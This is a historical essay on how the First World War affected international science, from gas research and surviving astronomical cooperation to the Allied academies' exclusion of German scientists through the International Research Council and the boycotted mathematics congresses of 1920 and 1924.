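Fritz Haber directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin and turned it over to war research. He organised the war's first large gas attack, in which German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915. He recruited scientists for the special gas troops, and by 1917 his institute had some 1,500 employees, about a tenth of them scientists. Seven men who worked on gas or on protection against it won a Nobel Prize during or after the war: Haber, Walther Nernst, Richard Willstätter, James Franck, Gustav Hertz, Otto Hahn and Heinrich Wieland. Franck, Hertz and Hahn served with the gas troops, while Willstätter developed filters for gas masks.

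Many Allied scientists who condemned their German colleagues for gas warfare were working on it themselves. After the attack at Ypres, the Académie des Sciences quickly appointed a commission on poison gases and enlisted 13 laboratories in Paris to study them and find defences. Victor Grignard, winner of the 1912 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, worked on making phosgene, a deadlier gas than chlorine, and on detecting mustard gas. By 1917, according to MacLeod, more than a fifth of the shells the Allies fired on the Western Front contained gas.

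The council of the Royal Society in London turned itself into a war committee soon after the fighting began, with subcommittees on food, explosives and other supplies. The American National Academy of Sciences needed a bigger change, because it existed mainly to confer honours. George Ellery Hale, its foreign secretary, began asking members of its council in the summer of 1915 whether they would support war service, according to the National Academies' *The National Academy of Sciences/National Research Council and World War I*. In April 1916, after a German submarine had torpedoed the passenger ship *Sussex*, the academy offered its help to President Wilson. Two months later, almost a year before the United States entered the war, it founded the National Research Council to coordinate research for defence, with Hale as chairman.

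Hale also called the war the greatest chance American scientists had ever had to advance research. He wanted the council to continue in peacetime, and it did. *Mobilizing US physics in World War I* (Hagmann, 2017) describes how Robert Millikan, a Chicago physicist and the council's vice-chairman, put more than 50 scientists to work on problems such as radio, camouflage and aircraft instruments. Ten research groups worked on detecting submarines.

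Scientists on the same side shared more than they had in peacetime. British, French and Italian scientists had been meeting since 1915 to coordinate arms production. In May 1917 a group that included Grignard and the Manchester physicist Ernest Rutherford travelled to the United States and briefed the Americans on submarine detection. They described the French physicist Paul Langevin's experiments with detecting submarines by the echoes of high-pitched sound sent out from a ship. The briefing saved American researchers a good deal of time, although nobody had an echo device ready for combat before the war ended. In July the British asked for 50 to 100 American scientists to work in their laboratories. By the end of the year Millikan was sending liaison officers to London, Paris and Rome.

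None of this was open science, however. In peacetime Langevin could have published his results, but now he passed them to an Allied committee. In December 1917 the National Research Council set up a Research Information Committee that worked with American military and naval intelligence. Millikan warned his committee members about German spies and reminded them that physicists were used to writing to colleagues abroad, a habit that had helped their research but was now a security risk.

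The suspicion extended to people with German names or parents. The police confiscated the radio set that Arthur Schuster, the Royal Society's German-born secretary, used at home to receive weather and solar observations from the Continent. When the British Association elected him president in 1915, newspapers campaigned for him to step down, and he took office as he learned that his son had been wounded at the Dardanelles. Hale tried to avoid hiring scientists with German sympathies. Otto Koppius, a German-born physicist in Millikan's old department who had been an American citizen since 1912, was so anxious about his origins that he asked to fight in France to prove his loyalty. Millikan told him to stay and teach physics.

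Late in 1914, Hale wrote to a German colleague that he sincerely regretted that the man had to leave his laboratory for the army, and that he hoped for an early return to the happy life of the past. Less than three years later, he cited gas warfare as a reason not to resume friendly relations with Germans soon.

Loeb also changed his mind. In October 1917 he told American colleagues that there were no friends or enemies in science. By May 1918 he was writing that the Germans had organised all the sciences as part of a plan for world domination, and that Americans needed their own journals to escape German leadership. He founded the *Journal of General Physiology* that year. Loeb had grown up and trained in Germany and had defended German authors even when it did him some harm, so his change suggests that few Americans were still willing to defend them by the end of the war.

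### Ties that held

Before the war, an astronomer who discovered a comet sent its position in code to a central bureau in Kiel, Germany, which telegraphed it to observatories around the world. The news had to travel quickly so that other observers could find the comet before it moved too far or faded, and the telegram also established who had seen it first. When the cables to Germany stopped working, even neutral astronomers lost the service. Edward Pickering, director of the Harvard Observatory, complained to Frank Dyson, Britain's Astronomer Royal, that there was no longer any official way to announce a discovery. They improvised a chain in which American observers telegraphed Pickering, who telegraphed Dyson, who telegraphed Allied and neutral observatories in Europe.

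At the same time, Elis Strömgren, the Swedish-born professor of astronomy in Copenhagen, offered to take over the work of the Kiel bureau until the war ended. Astronomers in the Central Powers knew and trusted him, and Denmark was neutral. British officials were uneasy about coded telegrams passing to and from a country next to Germany. The postmaster general forbade them, and refused again after Dyson handed over the key to the code. Many messages got through anyway, because the Post Office had little experience of censorship. Once the War Office took over censorship, it examined telegrams one by one and demanded deciphered copies. The directors of the Liverpool Observatory ordered their astronomer W. E. Plummer to stop sending telegrams because they appeared to help the enemy.

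The Copenhagen bureau nevertheless kept working throughout the war. Rebsdorf, in *‘Science is not national, but scientists are’*, records that Strömgren's admirers nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize in 1920, 1922 and 1923. They credited him with getting the main astronomical journals across the lines and publishing wartime papers by authors from Italy, Russia and British dependencies. One of them, the Swedish astronomer Östen Bergstrand, claimed that astronomy alone among the sciences had withstood the war. His claim was generous, since Rebsdorf lists nominators from Scandinavia, Germany and Austria-Hungary but none from an Allied country, and British astronomers had needed official permission to use the service. They still thought well of Strömgren, whom the Royal Astronomical Society in London elected a member in 1916.

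The treaty behind the International Geodetic Association expired at the end of 1916, and states at war with one another were not going to renew it together. Raoul Gautier, an astronomer in Geneva, and Hendricus van de Sande Bakhuyzen of Leiden, the association's secretary, persuaded six neutral states (Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) to continue the association on a smaller scale from 1917.

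Their main concern was the stations that tracked the movement of the earth's pole, since nobody could fill a gap in the measurements later. The American station at Gaithersburg had closed at the end of 1914, but observers at Mizusawa in Japan, Carloforte off the coast of Sardinia and Ukiah in California continued through the war. Japan, Italy and the United States all fought Germany, where the institute at Potsdam had been calculating the pole's path from these stations' observations. The work could survive this separation because each station followed a list of stars fixed in advance, so observers did not need to consult Potsdam before each observation.

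The International Bureau of Weights and Measures at Sèvres had the firmest legal basis of all, a treaty with no expiry date. The member states owned the Bureau jointly, and a Swiss physicist, Charles-Édouard Guillaume, directed it from 1915. The German astronomer Wilhelm Foerster, who had signed the Manifesto of the 93 and then Nicolai's protest against it, was president of its supervising committee until 1920. He could do little in that office during the war, and the general conference of member states did not meet between 1913 and 1921.

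The International Bureau of Weights and Measures did not depend on frequent meetings. Member states had held certified copies of the standard metre and kilogram since 1889, so their laboratories could work for years without contact with the bureau in Sèvres. Governments also had reason to want the same metre as their future trading partners. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles listed the Metre Convention among the technical agreements that would continue to apply between Germany and the Allies.

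Some honorary ties survived because nobody acted to end them. MacLeod finds no sign of expulsions or resignations between the Russian and German academies, although their countries fought for more than three years. In a one-sentence motion, *Antrag M. Plancks und A. Ermans vom 15. Juli 1915*, Planck and Erman (1915) proposed the delay that saved the Prussian Academy's French members from expulsion. Such memberships carried no research across the front, but they left formal ties that could be resumed after the war.

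### How relativity reached Britain

Einstein developed his general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as a curvature of space and time, in wartime Berlin, and British astronomers provided its most famous confirmation a year after the armistice. He had published a draft in 1913, but its equations lacked general covariance, meaning that they did not keep the same form in every system of coordinates. Einstein was unsure how much this mattered and discussed it by letter with the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz, whose criticism he valued more than almost anyone's. Lorentz thought the theory could do without general covariance, but in November 1915 Einstein found equations that had it.

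The new equations explained a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The planet's closest point to the sun shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein's calculation gave this figure. He also predicted that starlight grazing the sun would bend by 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian value. Astronomers could test this only during a total eclipse, when stars near the sun become visible.

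The war had already ruined one test of Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight. In August 1914 the Berlin astronomer Erwin Finlay-Freundlich was in the Crimea to photograph an eclipse when Germany declared war on Russia. The Russians interned him and seized his instruments. They let a party from the Lick Observatory in California stay because the Americans were neutral, but clouds covered the sun and the party had to leave its best equipment behind. Einstein was lucky that both attempts failed, because his draft theory predicted only half the bending that his later theory did, and good photographs would have counted against it.

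Einstein's final theory reached Britain through Leiden, where Lorentz taught and where the astronomer Willem de Sitter had begun to work out its consequences for astronomy. In 1916 de Sitter wrote about it to Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer and one of the secretaries of the Royal Astronomical Society. Eddington answered in June that he had heard only vague rumours of Einstein's new work and doubted that anyone in England knew the details. De Sitter sent him Einstein's long article on the theory and wrote three papers about it in English, which the society published in its *Monthly Notices* in 1916 and 1917. De Sitter could publish there because he was Dutch, whereas Einstein, living in Berlin, could hardly have done so. De Sitter's papers contained much of the mathematics British readers needed.

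Eddington mastered the theory and published a full report on it in 1918. Dyson was more sceptical but saw how to test it. In March 1917 he pointed out that during the eclipse of 29 May 1919 the sun would stand in front of the Hyades, an unusually bright star cluster, and he and Eddington began to plan for the eclipse.

In 1918 the government tried to conscript Eddington, who was a Quaker and a pacifist. Dyson wrote in his support, and a tribunal exempted Eddington for twelve months on condition that he continue his work and prepare for the eclipse. The instrument makers could do little until the armistice in November. In March 1919 Eddington's party sailed for Príncipe, an island off West Africa, and another party sailed for Sobral in Brazil.

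The best photographs from Sobral gave a deflection of 1.98 seconds of arc, and the few usable ones from Príncipe gave 1.61. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure, but its images were out of focus and the astronomers set them aside. In September Lorentz telegraphed the first results to Einstein, who still had no direct contact with Eddington. Dyson and his colleagues announced the confirmation in London on 6 November 1919, and Eddington wrote to Einstein for the first time the following month.

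Much of this depended on a few people, some harder to replace than others. If de Sitter had not written, Lorentz or another Dutch physicist might well have done so, and the German journals would have arrived eventually. Eddington would have been much harder to replace. Few British astronomers could follow the mathematics, and even fewer wanted to promote a theory from Berlin during the war. H. H. Turner, the professor of astronomy at Oxford, was among those who asked Schuster to resign because he was German. An editor who shared Turner's views might have found a reason not to print de Sitter's papers. Dyson mattered because he had the rank to organise an expedition and to keep Eddington out of prison.

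Without these men, British scientists would probably have learned the theory soon after the war, but too late to prepare for the eclipse of May 1919. The Lick astronomers had tried to test it in June 1918, when an eclipse crossed the United States, but their best instruments were still in Russia and the results were inconclusive. The next good opportunity came in September 1922, when a Lick party in Australia confirmed the prediction, so these few people probably brought the confirmation forward by about three years.

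They did it with connections and positions they already had in 1914. De Sitter had trained at the British observatory in Cape Town in the 1890s, Eddington had been a secretary of his society since 1912, and Dyson had been Astronomer Royal since 1910.

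## How the Allied academies designed the exclusion, 1916–1919

In November 1918, delegates met in Paris to plan how to run international science without Germany. SNAC's *Académie des sciences (France)*, an archive record of the meeting, lists Frank Dyson, who was then preparing for the eclipse that would test Einstein's theory, along with Arthur Schuster, George Ellery Hale and the mathematician Paul Painlevé, who had been prime minister of France a year earlier. The delegates founded the International Research Council (IRC) to govern international science through unions for the separate disciplines. Its exclusion rule barred the former Central Powers from both the council and the unions.

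### Letters between the academies

At the end of 1916 Gaston Darboux, a permanent secretary of the Académie des Sciences, wrote to Schuster at the Royal Society to suggest a meeting on organising international science after the war. *Reorganizing chemistry after World War I* (Fauque 2019) follows the talks from this letter to the founding of the IRC. In 1915 Darboux had doubted the case for expelling the manifesto's signatories, but according to *International Knowledge Flows* (Iaria and Waldinger 2015), by then he wanted to cut all scientific links with the Central Powers. He died a few weeks after writing the letter. His successor, Émile Picard, who had argued for the expulsions, returned to the subject of postwar organisation in July 1917.

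Hale had meanwhile sent both academies his own proposal. He was mainly interested in organisation. He wanted every country to set up a national research council for pure and applied science, like the one he chaired in Washington, and he wanted these councils to form an international federation. In the summer of 1918 he sent Schuster and Picard two printed memoranda. One set out the American council's rules for other countries to copy, and the other sketched a constitution for the federation. Hale's scheme would have worked equally well with German members, although he opposed an early return to friendly relations with German scientists.

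Picard's priority was the exclusion. In *Réorganiser les sciences après la Grande Guerre*, a lecture on the founding of the unions, Fauque (2019) credits the council's structure largely to Hale, and credits Picard with what its founders called the "questions of principle": the exclusion of the Central Powers and the rejection of the neutrals. The French geodesist Charles Lallemand, the Belgian astronomer Georges Lecointe and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra supported Picard on both.

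Schuster, who had helped to create the IAA, had less freedom than either man. British colleagues had tried to force him out of office over his German birth, so he was badly placed to plead for German scientists even if he had wanted to. He acted as a go-between, and in August 1917 he proposed a preliminary conference where the academies could agree on a common position. He later became the IRC's general secretary.

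The Americans missed that conference because wartime travel was difficult. French and British delegates met without them in December 1917 at Burlington House, the Royal Society's home in London. They decided to dissolve all the old international scientific associations and found new ones that excluded the Central Powers.

Surgeons from five Allied countries had made much the same decision a month earlier. At a meeting in Paris on 3 November 1917, they agreed to dissolve the International Surgical Society and replace it after the war with an "Inter-Allied" society, which surgeons from neutral countries could join. According to *Society Meetings* (1918), a news column in an American medical journal, German and Austrian members would get back their shares of any money left over, and the other members' shares would go towards scientific reparation in Belgium.

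The academies had not told Italy about their plan. In January 1918 the British ambassador in Rome reported that Rodolfo Lanciani, of the Accademia dei Lincei, had found out and wanted to know why nobody had invited the Italians. The Royal Society included the Italians, agreed to invite the Belgians and the Japanese, and appointed a committee to prepare a full conference of Allied academies.

The committee reported in April that friendly personal relations had held many of the prewar associations together. The IAA was harder to deal with because it belonged partly to the enemy. The associations for geodesy and seismology were also difficult, presumably because they rested on agreements between states and had their central bureaus in Potsdam and Strassburg. The committee concluded that the only option was to form Allied organisations without the Central Powers and, for some years, without the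 neutrals.

### London, October 1918

At a special meeting on 30 September 1918, the Académie des Sciences resolved that enemy states should be excluded from all international associations, and that the Allies should agree on new conventions as soon as circumstances allowed. Its delegates took these resolutions to London, where the first full conference of Allied academies met from 9 to 11 October. The second met in Paris from 26 to 29 November. The table gives the number of delegates at each conference, following Fauque.

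| Country | London, October 1918 | Paris, November 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 3 | 3 |
| Brazil | 1 | 1 |
| Britain | 12 | 9 |
| France | 7 | 12 |
| Italy | 1 | 5 |
| Japan | 2 | 2 |
| Poland | – | 1 |
| Romania | – | 5 |
| Serbia | 1 | 2 |
| United States | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 46 |

In London, 25 of the 33 delegates came from Britain, France and the United States. The delegates had the British committee's report, the French resolutions and Hale's memoranda to work from. Fauque finds that they drew most on the French resolutions, but also took up Hale's idea of an international organisation built from national research councils.

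The British meteorologist Napier Shaw (1923), in *The Meteorological Section of the International Geodetic and Geophysical Union*, prints the delegates' first resolution in the original French. It called for the countries at war with the Central Powers to withdraw from the existing scientific conventions as soon as they could, following each convention's own procedure, and to found new associations at once, possibly with the help of neutrals. The delegates were therefore careful to leave the old bodies legally, but a month before the armistice they were already starting on the new ones, without waiting for a peace treaty.

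They also issued a declaration that they could not resume personal relations with their enemies in scientific matters until the Central Powers "can be readmitted into the concert of civilized nations". In New Zealand, the Northern Advocate printed a blunter version, from a cable of 12 October, in *Scientists' Repudiation* (1918), under the words "Cut adrift from murderers". In this version, relations would resume once the enemy had renounced its policy of murders and outrages.

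The two versions differ on who could end the exclusion. A German government could renounce a policy by itself, but readmission needed other countries' consent, and the quoted sentence of the declaration does not specify who would decide when readmission had happened. This difference soon mattered, because the government that had invaded Belgium no longer existed when the academies met again. The Kaiser's abdication had been announced on 9 November, and Germany had become a republic.

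### Paris and the first unions

The delegates in Paris kept the exclusion. They turned the committee of enquiry appointed in London into the IRC and elected an executive committee of five, with Picard as president, Schuster as secretary, and Hale, Lecointe and Volterra as vice-presidents. Fauque identifies three of the five as defenders of the exclusion. The five came from France, Britain, the United States, Belgium and Italy, the countries that called themselves founders. Japan had sent delegates to both conferences but did not count as a founder because it had missed the preliminary talks.

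Astronomers had drafted statutes for their own union since the London conference. The Paris conference went through the draft article by article and used it as a basis for the IRC's statutes and as a model for other unions. Astronomers were probably ready first because they had the most practice. Lalli (2019), in *Patterns to scientific internationalism*, connects their head start with the prewar solar union, which Hale had organised, and with observatory directors' experience of running large projects. At the end of the conference, the astronomers and the geodesists approved rules for their unions.

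Chemists had more trouble, because some of them wanted to save the international body they already had. The International Association of Chemical Societies grew out of a 1911 meeting in Paris between the presidents of the French, German and British chemical societies, which the French chemist Albin Haller had prompted. Wilhelm Ostwald was the German president and William Ramsay the British one. By 1914 the association had 14 member societies and a large endowment from the Belgian industrialist Ernest Solvay, meant to last 29 years. Haller was its president when the war broke out, so he was the one who had to propose closing it.

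He hoped to replace it with a similar association of Allied chemical societies, and Solvay agreed to leave the money in place if the headquarters were in Brussels. But a group closer to the chemical industry wanted national federations that would represent manufacturers as well as academic chemists, an arrangement partly inspired by Hale. In April 1919, 43 chemists, 21 of them French, met in Paris and voted for the industrial group's plan. They put the headquarters in Paris, in the building of the French industrial society, and chose as president Charles Moureu, who, like Picard, had argued for the expulsions of 1915. Fauque finds it hard not to see this as a French coup.

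Haller wrote to the 14 societies of the old association and reported the result at Brussels in July. Eleven had replied, and seven of them had agreed to dissolve the association, replace it with one that excluded the Central Powers, and return Solvay's money. Seven was only half of the membership, but the chemists at the meeting treated it as sufficient. They revised their statutes several times and then founded the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. Haller wrote to Solvay that he had tried hard to win his colleagues over and had failed, and the new union never received any of Solvay's money.

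Sources disagree on how many unions came out of Brussels. Fox counts four in a short history, *The International Research Council and Its Unions, 1919-1931*, while Fauque counts three: astronomy, geodesy and geophysics, and chemistry. The fourth was probably biology. Iaria and Waldinger also date that union to 1919, but Fauque says it joined the IRC only in 1925. The first five unions to have officers, including biology and radio science, all had French presidents. In the astronomers' union, 21 Frenchmen held 69 of the 287 commission places (24%).

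French chemists also made French the official language of their union, but allowed English for all purposes. Fox writes that the new system even forbade the use of German.

The plan to replace the old associations suited some sciences badly. Shaw, the first president of the meteorological section of the geodesy and geophysics union, thought the section was new in having money to spend. In 1922 it had 32,542 francs and expected another 22,400 a year. He left routine weather observations to the existing cooperation among national weather services, which had covered the land since 1873 and the sea since 1853, because he thought it close to absurd to start that work again. He also insisted that atmospheric research needed observations from all parts of the world, yet his section could not have German or Austrian members.

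### The case for exclusion and the objections to it

The Allied academies publicly justified the exclusion by pointing to how the Central Powers had fought the war. Fauque traces the idea of keeping Germany out of all post-war scientific bodies to the destruction of Louvain's library, the killing of Belgian civilians, the Manifesto of the 93 and the gas attack at Ypres. She writes that for several years after the war, Allied scientists could not imagine sitting at the same table as German colleagues.

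Belgian and French scientists had the strongest grounds for the exclusion. The German army had held nearly all of Belgium and much of northern France for four years, and few of the manifesto's signatories had publicly retracted its claims about Belgium. To a Belgian astronomer in 1918, a proposal to meet them as if nothing had happened would have sounded like a request to accept the manifesto's account of his country.

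Allied scientists also wanted to end their dependence on German institutions. Before the war, Germany had tended to host the central offices of joint projects, and chemists usually looked up earlier work in German publications. The chemists who met in Paris in April 1919 hoped to create an Allied periodical to index the chemical literature independently of the German ones.

These are serious reasons, but not all of them support the rule the academies adopted. The manifesto was at most a reason to bar its signatories. To prevent German domination, the academies could have moved the central offices to Brussels or Geneva and limited the number of posts any one country held, which would also have restrained the French. Only the refusal to sit at the same table with Germans required excluding all of them. Those feelings were real, but the academies set their rules for twelve years, and nobody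 in 1919 could know that the feelings would last that long.

Some Allied scientists had doubts at the time. The delegates in Paris argued at length over questions of principle before they agreed on the statutes. Hale had opposed striking Germans off the American academy's list. Four of the eleven chemical societies that answered Haller did not accept both of his proposals, although part of their objection may have concerned the money. Scholars in neutral countries objected more strongly. Fox describes the unease of Dutch scientists, who traditionally had close ties with colleagues in Germany and Austria. Iaria and Waldinger report that the council's bias against the Central Powers put the neutrals off at first.

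None of these critics had much influence on the outcome. The neutrals were not at the meeting, and the Allied doubters mostly had other priorities. Hale cared more about his councils, and Haller about his association and its endowment. Picard and his supporters put the exclusion first, and they had brought a finished text to London.

### Brussels and the statutes

The third conference opened on 18 July 1919 in the Palais des Académies in Brussels, with 225 delegates from twelve countries. The Allies had signed the Treaty of Versailles with Germany three weeks earlier. *Opposition to the boycott of German mathematics in the early 1920s* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2011) describes the IRC as one of the treaty's consequences. The treaty may have hardened feelings, but the academies had agreed on the exclusion in London eight months before the signing. The governments were more lenient than their scholars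 in one respect, because the treaty kept the Metre Convention. France and Germany therefore went on sharing the bureau at Sèvres, while their astronomers could not belong to the same union.

The delegates debated the IRC's statutes on 19, 22 and 25 July and approved them on the 25th. According to MacTutor's *The International Astronomical Union*, formal adoption followed on 28 July, when the assembly closed. The assembly unanimously approved the new unions that day and passed their statutes without reading them aloud. Shaw summarises the IRC's twenty-five statutes, which were divided into eight chapters.

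The council was to coordinate international work in science, promote new unions, direct work in fields that had no suitable association, and deal with governments. The delegates carried a wartime division into peacetime by including the words "in accordance with Article 1 of the resolution of London" in the clause on new unions. The London resolution recognised only two kinds of country: those at war with the Central Powers, which would found the new bodies, and neutrals, which might help.

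The IRC's members were countries rather than individual scientists. A country could join through its national academy, its research council, a similar institution or its government. This was a partial defeat for Hale, since a research council was now only one of several options, and in Britain the Royal Society took on the role itself. Membership by country also made the exclusion easy to enforce, because the IRC could bar whole states instead of judging scientists one at a time. Lalli attributes this form of membership partly to the political climate after the war, since it let the founders carry out their decision to exclude the Central Powers' scientists.

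The council left the unions free to organise themselves, and Lalli finds nothing in the council's statutes about their internal structure. But each union needed the council's approval for its own statutes, which gave the council control over membership. The International Astronomical Union accepted this explicitly in its *Statutes of Convention*, which make the admission of any country subject to the council's regulations, so the astronomers could not have invited Germany even if they had all wanted to.

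The astronomers' union also applied the rule to individuals. Its president could invite guests to an assembly only if they were subjects of a member country or of a country entitled to join, and its committees could add outside experts only from member countries. Wartime laws on trading with the enemy had mostly applied according to where a person lived, but the union went by nationality. A Swiss astronomer working in Berlin could therefore come as a guest once Switzerland was entitled to join, but a German working in Zurich could not.

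The council had its legal seat in Brussels, under Belgian law. A general assembly was to meet there every three years, and the executive committee ran the council between meetings. Each country's votes and fees depended on its population.

The council's statutes ran from 1 January 1920 to 31 December 1931, when the IAU's also expired. Members could then renew them. Until that date, anyone who wanted to admit the Central Powers needed enough votes to change the rules.

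### How a minority could keep the rule

In the IAU, each delegate had a vote on scientific questions, but on administrative questions countries voted by population. A country with fewer than 5 million people had one vote, rising in steps to five for a country with more than 20 million, and countries could count the inhabitants of their colonies. The statutes were hard to change because any change needed two-thirds of the votes of all member countries. The Paris conference had worked from one draft for both the IAU and the IRC, so the IRC's voting system was probably similar.

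Suppose that ten countries vote on whether to drop the exclusion. France, Italy and Belgium, the home countries of Picard and his three allies, vote against. The other seven vote in favour. Leaving colonies aside, the count looks like this:

| Countries | Population of each | Votes of each | Votes in favour | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Italy | over 20 million | 5 | | 10 |
| Belgium | 5 to 10 million | 2 | | 2 |
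| Britain, United States | over 20 million | 5 | 10 | |
| Netherlands, Sweden | 5 to 10 million | 2 | 4 | |
| Denmark, Norway, Switzerland | under 5 million | 1 | 3 | |
| Total | | | 17 | 12 |

Seven of the ten countries want the change, but they have only 17 of the 29 votes (59%) and need 20, so the exclusion stays. Even if Belgium changed sides, the total in favour would be 19, so France and Italy could block the change by themselves.

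Counting colonies would not have given the proposal enough votes. With the Dutch East Indies included, the Netherlands would have had five votes instead of two, but the proposal would still have had only 20 of 32 votes, when it needed 22. The four British dominions had their own votes, seven in total. If all four had joined and voted with Britain in the original example, the supporters would have had 24 of 36 votes, exactly the two-thirds needed. One more country on the other side, such as Poland or Romania, would have defeated them again.

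Absence also helped the defenders of the exclusion, because the two-thirds majority was calculated from all eligible votes, not just those cast. A country that sent neither a delegate nor a postal vote therefore had the same effect as one that voted no.

Iaria and Waldinger conclude that the population rule gave the United States, Britain and France effective control of the IRC. This overstates their power under the astronomers' voting scale, which capped each country at five votes and gave Italy and Japan as many as each of those three. Large countries voting together could easily block a change but could not pass one without other countries' votes.

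### Why the neutrals came last

The planners saw the neutrals as a problem from the start. The British committee wanted to keep them out for some years, and the London resolution mentioned only their possible help. In November 1918 Haller proposed that neutral chemists might join later, if the Allies approved of them. The planners were wary probably because Dutch, Swiss and Scandinavian delegates had no quarrel with German science and would have argued against the exclusion while it was still a draft.

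By May 1919 the executive committee had a list of neutral countries to invite. On 28 July the assembly adopted the statutes and voted unanimously to invite thirteen countries. The International Research Council's *International de Recherches Council* (1928), a later printing of the statutes, lists them: Argentina, Chile, China, Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Mexico, Monaco, the Netherlands, Norway, Siam, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

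Some of the thirteen had not been neutral. China and Siam had declared war on Germany in 1917. Czechoslovakia was founded only in October 1918, and its scientists had spent the war as subjects of Austria-Hungary. Eligibility depended on a scientist's country, so a chemist in Prague who had made explosives for the Austrian army now qualified, while one in Vienna who had refused to make them did not. Finland had been on the May list but was not invited until 1925.

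An American account, *International Union of Academies and the American Council of Learned Societies*, presents the invitations as a natural step from war to peace, with a council that was "no longer an engine of war" opening itself to neutral academies. The Allies also had a practical reason to invite the neutrals quickly. Six neutral countries had been running what remained of the International Geodetic Association since 1917, and all six were among the thirteen invited. If the IRC had shut them out for years, they could have kept the association going and invited Germany back, creating a rival with a better claim to be international.

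Iaria and Waldinger write that the neutral countries accepted the invitation to join the council because they feared scientific isolation. The Netherlands joined the council and several unions despite its misgivings. The neutrals had no part in writing the statutes, and they could now change them only by persuading the countries that had.

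## The exclusion in practice, 1919–1925

The exclusion rule applied only to the IRC and its unions, but the boycott reached much further. In 1919 no large international congress admitted German scientists, even if its organisers had no ties to the council. Karl Kerkhof, who ran a Berlin office that documented the boycott, later estimated how quickly this changed, and Iaria and colleagues report his figures.

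| Years | Share of large international congresses closed to Germans |
|---|---|
| 1919 | all |
| 1920 | about 85% |
| 1921–1922 | about 60% |
| 1924–1925 | about 50% |
| After 1926 | under 15% |

Kerkhof published in Germany in 1940, when the country was again at war with Britain and France and old grievances were useful propaganda, so he had a motive to count doubtful cases as closed. But he also recorded a steady decline in exclusions, which did not support the grievance, and the better-documented congresses fit his pattern. His figures probably show the direction of the change correctly, but they are only a rough guide to its size.

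The percentages also don't reflect the growing number of large congresses, which rose steadily from fewer than 20 in 1919 to 110 in 1926. If about 90 met in 1925, about 45 of them were closed to Germans, more than twice as many as in 1919. German scientists could also attend far more meetings than in 1919.

### Mathematics: Strasbourg and Toronto

The mathematicians had planned to hold their 1916 congress in Stockholm, but it was cancelled. They next met in September 1920 in Strasbourg, which France had just recovered from Germany. The French mathematician Gabriel Koenigs had suggested the city at the IRC's founding assembly in Brussels, and the mathematicians there agreed unanimously.

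The 1920 International Congress of Mathematicians met in the main building of the University of Strasbourg, which the Germans had built after annexing Alsace. In his opening speech, which MacTutor's *1920 ICM* prints in translation, Émile Picard said that the French organisers had chosen Strasbourg to pay homage to Alsace. He also said that scholars who respected one another needed to be reconciled after the war, but he cannot have meant Germans. In his closing speech, he left it to a later generation to decide whether enough time and sincere repentance would allow relations with the Germans to resume.

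The French foreign ministry gave 10,000 francs towards the congress, and Koenigs called the event a great patriotic and scientific demonstration. The physicist Pierre Weiss lectured on how the French army had located enemy guns by their sound. According to Schappacher, 80 of the 200 mathematicians who came were French.

Iaria and colleagues counted attendance by country from the congress proceedings. Their figures are higher than the number of mathematicians, apparently because they include family members, 57 of whom attended at Strasbourg.

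| Congress | From Germany | From France | From the United States | From all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 1908 | 174 | 92 | 27 | 700 |
| Cambridge (England), 1912 | 70 | 45 | 87 | 709 |
| Strasbourg, 1920 | 0 | 112 | 15 | 257 |
| Toronto, 1924 | 0 | 45 | 270 | 626 |
| Bologna, 1928 | 106 | 91 | 76 | 1,116 |

The missing Germans account for only part of the drop in attendance in 1920. Travel was expensive so soon after the war, and some mathematicians stayed away in protest. Gösta Mittag-Leffler, who was to have hosted the congress in Stockholm, never accepted the Strasbourg meeting as a true congress in the series. Norbert Wiener, a young American who went mainly to meet the Strasbourg mathematician Maurice Fréchet, later wrote that he regretted sanctioning the meeting by attending.

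The best-known protest came from G. H. Hardy, one of England's leading mathematicians, who did not go to Strasbourg either. In September 1921 he wrote to Mittag-Leffler from Jena, where he had just attended the German mathematicians' annual meeting. In the letter, which Siegmund-Schultze quotes, Hardy refused to take part in any congress that excluded the mathematicians of particular countries, "for good reasons or for bad". He thought the Germans' conduct in the war, which he did not dispute, had no bearing on who could attend a mathematics congress.

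The next congress was supposed to take place in the United States. Leonard Dickson of the University of Chicago had issued the invitation at Strasbourg with the unanimous support of the American members of the new mathematical union. MacTutor's *1924 ICM* notes that he did not have the approval of the American Mathematical Society. When the society realised that the exclusion would apply, it refused to help pay for the congress. The French would not attend a congress that included Germans, according to the Fields Institute's *Fields Brings the 1924 ICM to Toronto*.

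The Canadian mathematician John Charles Fields then offered to host the congress in Toronto. He had studied in Göttingen and Berlin and admired German universities, but he was close to leading French mathematicians and knew how they felt. He was also unwilling to ask for Canadian public money to bring Germans over. He accepted the rule, raised enough donations to pay many Europeans' travel costs, and welcomed 444 participants in August 1924. The title page of the proceedings carried a statement that the congress had conformed to the IRC's regulations.

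Hardy stayed away again. The applied mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson, of Harvard's School of Public Health, said that Hardy's friend Oswald Veblen of Princeton and every mathematician at Harvard had stayed away too. Fields answered that Harvard's most eminent mathematician, George Birkhoff, had been on a lecture tour in California, so not every absence was a protest.

Those who did come showed little enthusiasm for the exclusion. At the union's assembly on 15 August, the American delegates asked the IRC to consider whether it was time to lift its restrictions, and the delegates from Britain, Italy, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden supported them.

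Wilson explained the American position to Picard in a long letter that December. He was an unlikely critic of the boycott, since he disliked German scholars, had studied in Paris by choice, and had warned in 1918 that Germany could use its scientific review journals to influence opinion abroad. He told Picard that he would rather meet the French if he had to choose, but that most American mathematicians wanted to meet both, and many had closer friends in Germany than in France. About a dozen of the leading American mathematicians had discussed the matter in Toronto, and only one was ready to readmit the Germans even if it meant losing the French.

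By threatening to stay away, the French therefore gained something close to a veto. Most of the Americans who opposed the exclusion would not break with France over it, and Hardy and Veblen refused to attend, so they could not vote.

### Physics: empty chairs and an idle union

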